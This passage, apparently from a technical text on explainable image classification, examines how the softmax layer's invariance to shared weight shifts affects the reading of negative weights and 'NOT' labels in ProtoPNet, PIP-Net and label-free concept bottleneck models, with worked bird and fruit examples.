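The choice of comparison class also affected the scores. On Birds-525, comparing with the second most probable class gave a relative drop of 0.198, while comparing with the fourth gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM with no comparison. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second class directly optimizes this measure, which also compares the target with its closest competitor. The fourth class can still be a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know why the model rejected it.

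CASE takes a class's rivals from the confusion matrix, so the list is the same for every photograph of that class. This suits questions about the model's usual mistakes, but the list can leave out the rival for a particular photograph. If the model usually confuses lynxes with cats but gives lynx and fox similar scores on one photograph, the list may not include the fox.

A dissimilar rival can work better than a look-alike for outlining a whole object. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Class Activation Map Generation by Representative Class Selection and Multi-Layer Feature Fusion*, trained a separate two-class network for every pair of 20 classes and compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines. The overlap for cats was 0.54 when the other class was chair and 0.37 when it was cow. Almost any part of a cat distinguishes it from a chair, but cats and cows share more features. Each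 pair had its own network, so these maps don't explain the choices of any single classifier with all 20 classes.

All of these methods can compare only classes in the label set. If the label set lacked the Grandala, the model would have no weights for it, so these methods couldn't show how the model might distinguish a Blue Grosbeak from a Grandala.

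## Negative weights in prototype and concept networks

Instead of using heatmaps to explain a network after training, some researchers build networks whose last layer people can read directly, because each feature has a picture or a name, such as a sparrow's head or "citrus fruit". Many designers also try to avoid negative weights, so that each prediction depends on what a photograph contains rather than what it lacks. However, adding the same vector to every class's weight vector can change the signs of the weights without changing the softmax predictions, so a network without negative weights can make exactly the same predictions as one with them.

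### Prototypes with weights of 1 and −0.5

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with prototypes, or stored parts of training photographs. The network turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature vectors and finds the one closest to each prototype. If the distance is d, the similarity score is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

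where ε is a small constant. The score is always positive and rises as the distance shrinks. For the 200 bird species in CUB, the network has ten prototypes per species. A last layer without biases multiplies the 2,000 scores by class weights to get the logits, and a softmax follows.

At first, the last layer stays fixed while the rest of the network learns. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other 199. The program then moves every prototype to the nearest patch from a training photograph of its species. Finally, it trains the last layer alone, with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights that started at −0.5. Chen and colleagues want these weights close to zero so that the model relies less on ruling out other species to identify a bird.

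In their example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head. The table uses only these two prototypes.

| Weight for own species | Weight for other species | Clay-coloured logit | Brewer's logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.23 | −0.53 | 3.76 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 5.93 | 2.17 | 3.76 |
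| 1 | 0 | 3.95 | 1.45 | 2.51 |

Adding 0.5 to every class's weight on each prototype turns the first row into the second. The negative weights disappear, but the odds of clay-coloured against Brewer's sparrow stay at 43 to 1. Replacing −0.5 with 0 while keeping the 1 changes the model, because the difference between the two weights falls from 1.5 to 1 and the odds fall to 12 to 1.

The same holds for the whole network. If S_k is the sum of the similarity scores for the ten prototypes of species k, its logit with the starting weights is

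S_k − 0.5 Σ_{j≠k} S_j = 1.5 S_k − 0.5 Σ_j S_j.

The last sum is the same for every species, so the softmax cancels it. Using weights of 1 and 0 instead multiplies all differences between logits by two thirds, which makes the predictions less confident but doesn't change which species ranks first.

Chen and colleagues argue that the negative weights help the network learn distinctive prototypes, because a photograph that resembles another species' prototype gets a lower probability for its own species. But weights of 1.5 and 0 would have the same effect, by raising the other species' logit instead of lowering the correct one. The loss and all its gradients would be the same, so training would produce the same network apart from rounding errors.

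The shift also extends their theorem that moving the prototypes by small amounts can't change a prediction if the top logit leads the next by enough. The proof assumes weights of 1 and 0, but the network still has its starting weights of 1 and −0.5 when the prototypes first move. These weights make all differences between logits 1.5 times as large, so the theorem also holds for them if the required lead is multiplied by 1.5.

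### What the penalty removes

The penalty in the final stage does not apply to a prototype's weight for its own species. Adding 0.5 to all 200 weights on a prototype therefore reduces its penalty to zero without changing any prediction. Doing this for every prototype gives the network all the zeros that Chen and colleagues want.

The penalty discourages differences among the other 199 weights. For given pairwise differences, it is smallest when the median of those 199 weights is zero, much as a lasso penalty on every class would put zero at the median of all 200. It does not penalize a large gap between the sparrow's own weight and the rest, but it does penalize using the sparrow-head prototype to tell a gull from a woodpecker. The penalty therefore gives the prototype a simpler role, which does not depend on the zero point because if all 199 weights are equal, they stay equal after any shift.

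Reasoning by exclusion is still possible without negative weights. Suppose the only two species are the clay-coloured sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, and similarity to the clay-coloured sparrow's head has a weight of 1.5 for the first and 0 for the second. If that similarity falls from 3.954 to 1, the probability of Brewer's sparrow rises from 0.02 to 0.66, although its own logit hasn't changed.

The zero point also matters when people edit such networks. In one example from *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), a user requires a coefficient of at least 10 on one prototype for the Black-footed Albatross. In an unrestricted softmax layer, adding a large enough constant to every class's weight on that prototype would meet this requirement without changing any prediction. The paper's method instead sharply lowered the weights on the albatross's other prototypes and moderately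 changed those on prototypes of the runner-up, the Sooty Albatross. Requiring a minimum difference between the two albatrosses' weights would express the user's wish more precisely.

### Making any softmax layer non-negative

Any softmax layer has an equivalent without negative weights. For each feature i, subtract the smallest class weight on that feature from every class's weight:

w'_ki = w_ki − min_j w_ji.

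In the mean-centered version of the cat, lynx and truck classifier, the smallest weights are −4/3 on fur, −2/3 on wheels and −2/3 on tufts. Subtracting each feature's smallest weight from that feature's weight in every class gives (2, 0, 0) for cat, (2, 0, 2) for lynx and (0, 2, 0) for truck, which are the original weights. A rule against negative weights therefore doesn't exclude any set of softmax predictions by itself.

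The non-negativity rule does restrict the model when combined with sparsity. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 for one class, −1 for another and 0 for the remaining 98. Adding 1 to every weight removes the negative one but raises the number of non-zero weights from 2 to 99. If a layer must be both sparse and non-negative, a typical feature must have a weight of zero, the lowest allowed, for most classes. The feature can then count more for a few classes than for the rest, but it can't count less for just a few.

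*QPM* (2025) allows only weights of 0 and 1, typically with five ones per class. If a feature has weight 0 for some classes and 1 for others, adding any nonzero constant to all of them would break this rule, so the shared vector is fixed on that feature. But subtracting one class's weights from another's can still produce negative numbers. For example, two birds that share four of their five features differ by +1 on one feature and −1 on another.

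### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, restrict the last layer to non-negative weights and train it to have many zeros. At each position in the photograph, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. The presence x_d of prototype d is its highest value at any position. The score of class k is the weighted sum

s_k = Σ_d w_kd x_d.

At test time the network outputs these scores without a softmax. Nauta and colleagues compare the network to a scoring sheet, where each part found in the photograph adds points to the classes it supports. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) likewise explains the rule as a way to make prototypes only add evidence for a class.

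Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes the scores but not which class scores highest. If we add 5 to every class's weight on a prototype of tree leaves, a photograph of an empty forest that scored 0 for every class may now score 5 for every class. Nauta and colleagues use near-zero scores to recognise unfamiliar photographs. They trained a model on 37 breeds of cats and dogs and set thresholds that accepted 95% of photographs of those animals, but only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Adding a shared vector could spoil this test by raising the scores of unfamiliar photographs.

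Training does use a softmax, but it first replaces each score s_k with log(s_k² + 1). The exponential in the softmax undoes the logarithm, so the probability of class k is

(s_k² + 1) / Σ_j (s_j² + 1).

With scores of 3 and 1, the first class has a probability of 10/12 = 0.83. Adding 2 to both scores lowers it to 26/36 = 0.72, so PIP-Net lacks shift invariance in training as well. The formula also only makes sense for non-negative scores, because a score of −3 would count as much as a score of 3.

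The rule against negative weights thus has an effect in PIP-Net, and so does the sparsity. With 768 prototypes, 99.3% of the weights for the CUB birds are zero, leaving about five non-zero weights per species. An explanation of the predicted species needs four prototypes on average. The network classified 84.3% of the photographs correctly, so it can still be accurate under this restriction.

Even when the scores are meaningful, a list of points for one class doesn't explain why the model predicted that class rather than another. According to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), a PIP-Net explanation shows the prototypes whose weight for the predicted class exceeds a threshold. The explanations for two similar classes can therefore be nearly identical, as with the heatmaps of the two blue birds.

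Proving that a prediction follows from a list of prototypes takes more work. *Beyond L₂* (2026) starts with every prototype that has a non-zero weight for PIP-Net's predicted class. These prototypes determine that class's score exactly. It also limits how strongly any other prototype could be present, since other prototypes could raise a rival class's score. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) describes a similar problem for ProtoPNet, using an example with two penguin species in which justifying the decision requires less active prototypes as well as the most active one.

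With only two classes, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so adding to one logit has the same effect as subtracting that amount from the other. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses non-negative weights and no biases, and describes each logit as an exact sum of supporting evidence. But if a prototype of thick horns had a weight of 3 for male and 1 for female, each unit of its activation would raise the male logit by 2 more than the female logit, so it would count against female despite its positive weight for that class.

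### Evidence from what is missing

Some researchers think that networks should use negative evidence. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) describes two classes, A and B, that share N features, while A has one more. If only present features count, A has N + 1 pieces of evidence and B has N. Counting the absence of the extra feature as evidence for B gives both classes N + 1.

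With equal weights and no biases, this imbalance means B can never win. Let N be 4 and every weight 1. When the extra feature is present, A beats B by 5 to 4, and when it is absent, they tie at 4. Giving B a weight of −1 on the extra feature doesn't break the tie, because that weight has no effect when the feature is absent. A linear layer can break it by also giving B a bias of 1, which adds a point when the feature is absent and cancels the −1 when it is present. A then wins 5 to 4 when the feature is present, and B wins 5 to 4 when it is absent.

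Under softmax, the negative weight is unnecessary, though the bias is still essential. Adding 1 to both classes' weights on the extra feature makes them 2 for A and 0 for B, and the predictions stay the same with B's bias still at 1.

A layer without biases could instead give B a weight of 1.1 on each shared feature. B would then win 4.4 to 4 when the extra feature is absent and lose 5 to 4.4 when it is present. But the scoring sheet would make the shared features look like evidence for B over A, when B's larger weights only make up for the missing bias. Banning both negative weights and biases can therefore make the remaining weights harder to interpret.

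*Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) reviews NP-ProtoPNet, a version of ProtoPNet that deliberately uses negative reasoning and was tested on X-rays for signs of Covid-19. The review warns that negative evidence can dominate when a model is very confident about what a picture doesn't show but only mildly confident about what it does. The concern is reasonable, but adding up negative points can't measure it in a softmax layer. In the sparrow example, the clay-coloured sparrow has 0.72 negative points with weights of 1 and −0.5, and none with the equivalent weights of 1.5 and 0.

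### Concepts with the label "NOT"

A concept bottleneck model estimates how strongly named concepts appear in a photograph, then uses a linear layer to predict the class from those estimates. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use GPT-3 to list concepts for each class and CLIP to train a detector for each concept. They rescale each concept's activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training data. The last layer uses softmax and an elastic-net penalty that is 99% lasso, strong enough to leave 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Their ImageNet model uses 4,505 concepts and is 72% accurate, compared with 76% for the original network.

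In diagrams of the last layer, Oikarinen and colleagues put "NOT" before the name of any concept with a negative weight. For the CIFAR-10 class "automobile", these labels include "NOT a tail" and "NOT large antlers (on males)". A reader could easily conclude that the model recognises a car partly from the absence of antlers.

Because the layer is sparse, a "NOT" label contains some information about the model's predictions. The ImageNet model has 34,550 non-zero weights, so an average concept has a non-zero weight for only about eight of the 1,000 classes. Most classes therefore have a weight of zero for a typical concept, and a negative weight means that the concept counts less for this class than for most others. That comparison holds after any shift. Subtracting a concept's smallest weight from all 1,000 of its weights would remove its "NOT" labels but usually leave 999 of the weights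 non-zero.

If one class has a lower weight on a concept than another, that does not mean the class requires the concept to be absent. If "automobile" has a negative weight on antlers and "frog" has a weight of zero, antlers raise the odds of frog against automobile, although neither has antlers. The negative weight may come from distinguishing automobiles from deer or from suppressing noise, and its sign doesn't show which.

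In explanations of single photographs, "NOT" instead marks a concept whose activation is below the training average. A concept's contribution to a class is its weight times its activation, so a negative weight and a negative activation together count in favour of the class. In one example, Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the lack of "a rosy breast" makes the model more confident that a bird is a Red-headed Woodpecker.

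Suppose the activation is −1.2, the woodpecker's weight is −0.5 and the other species have a weight of 0. The missing rosy breast then adds 0.6 to the woodpecker's logit. Adding 0.5 to every species' weight reduces this contribution to zero and subtracts 0.6 from every other species' logit. The predictions stay the same, but the rosy breast no longer appears in the woodpecker's explanation.

### Orange and lemon

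Oikarinen and colleagues show the weights for "Orange" and "Lemon" side by side to illustrate how their ImageNet model separates two similar classes. "Citrus fruit" is strongly connected to both classes. Orange colours have positive weights for "Orange", while yellow colours and limes have positive weights for "Lemon". A second diagram compares two scene classes, "Mountain" and "Mountain Snowy". A high elevation supports both, concepts related to snow and ice support only "Mountain Snowy", and "lava" and "crater" support "Mountain".

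The table uses made-up weights to show which parts of such a diagram stay the same after a shift. The shift subtracts 0.8 from every class's weight on citrus fruit.

| Concept | Orange | Lemon | Orange after shift | Lemon after shift | Orange minus lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus fruit | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Orange colour | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Yellow colour | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

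After the shift, the diagram would show "NOT citrus fruit" for lemon and no connection between citrus fruit and orange. In both versions, the choice between the two fruits depends on colour and hardly at all on citrus fruit. The shift also changes the citrus weight of most other classes from 0 to −0.8, so citrus fruit still favours both orange and lemon over them. Readers can subtract one class's weight from the other's only when the diagram shows both classes.

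When Oikarinen and colleagues correct mistakes by hand, they too work with the difference between two classes. They choose a concept, raise its weight for the correct class by Δw and lower it for the wrongly predicted class by the same amount. The required change is

Δw = (Δa + b) / 2x,

where Δa is the wrong class's lead in logits, b is the desired lead for the correct class and x is the concept's activation. With a lead of 1, a desired lead of 0.2 and an activation of 3, Δw is 0.2. Five such edits to the ImageNet model corrected 38 predictions and spoiled 17, which raised its accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%.

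One of their examples uses "a green color" to change a prediction from cricket to grasshopper. If the cricket's weight on green started at zero, the edit would give crickets the label "NOT a green color". Adding 2Δw to the grasshopper's weight alone would change the odds between the two insects by the same amount without creating that label, but it would affect the other classes differently.

### Concepts that overlap

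With so many concepts, even the difference between two classes' weights may not be unique. The ImageNet model's 4,505 concept activations are all linear combinations of 2,048 network features, so each class's weights can change in at least 2,457 directions without affecting any photograph's logits. Which of these equivalent weights the model learns depends on the penalty.

To check consistency, Oikarinen and colleagues had GPT-3 generate a new list of concepts. The new model's accuracy was 71.89%, almost the same as before, but its predictions could depend on quite different concepts and weights. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) prove in *VLG-CBM* that even randomly chosen concept detectors can reproduce any linear classifier if there are at least as many concepts as features. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the antler detector responds to antlers, as any reading of "NOT large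 antlers" assumes it does.

Overlapping concepts can also change the sign of a weight within a single class. *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026) describes a model that detects pain in sheep from the states of different regions of the face. The scores for each region's states add up to one, as word shares do, so the weights are determined only up to a constant per region. For example, if upright and flat ears have weights of −1 and 1 for "pain", weights of 0 and 2 with a bias lower by 1 give the same logit.

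With a softmax over several classes, this freedom comes on top of the shared vector. For classes k and j and two states s and t of the same region, the quantity that remains unchanged is

(w_ks − w_js) − (w_kt − w_jt).

It measures how much more state s favours class k over class j than state t does.

### Reasons to avoid minus signs

Designers have good practical reasons to prefer positive evidence. Srivastava and colleagues object that explanations from the earlier label-free model often use negative concepts, which they consider less informative. Many birds lack a rosy breast, so its absence does little to identify a bird's species. Their own model still allows negative weights, but it uses an object detector to label concepts more accurately and limits how many concepts each decision uses. *Show and Tell* (2025) also keeps an elastic-net layer that allows negative weights.

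There is less evidence on how well people understand negative weights. In one of their user studies, Oikarinen and colleagues asked people to compare explanations from different models, but showed only concepts with positive weights and positive activations to avoid confusion. The ratings therefore do not cover the "NOT" labels. Which concepts appear also depends on the shared vector, since a shift can move a concept into or out of the list.

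When the features can't be negative, as in ProtoPNet, designers can compare two classes without showing minus signs or restricting the model. For each feature, they subtract the smaller of the two class weights from both, which leaves the difference on one class and zero on the other. In the sparrow example, the clay-coloured head would give 1.5 × 3.954 = 5.93 points to the clay-coloured sparrow, and the Brewer's head would give 1.5 × 1.447 = 2.17 points to Brewer's sparrow. The difference between the two species' totals is exactly their log-odds.
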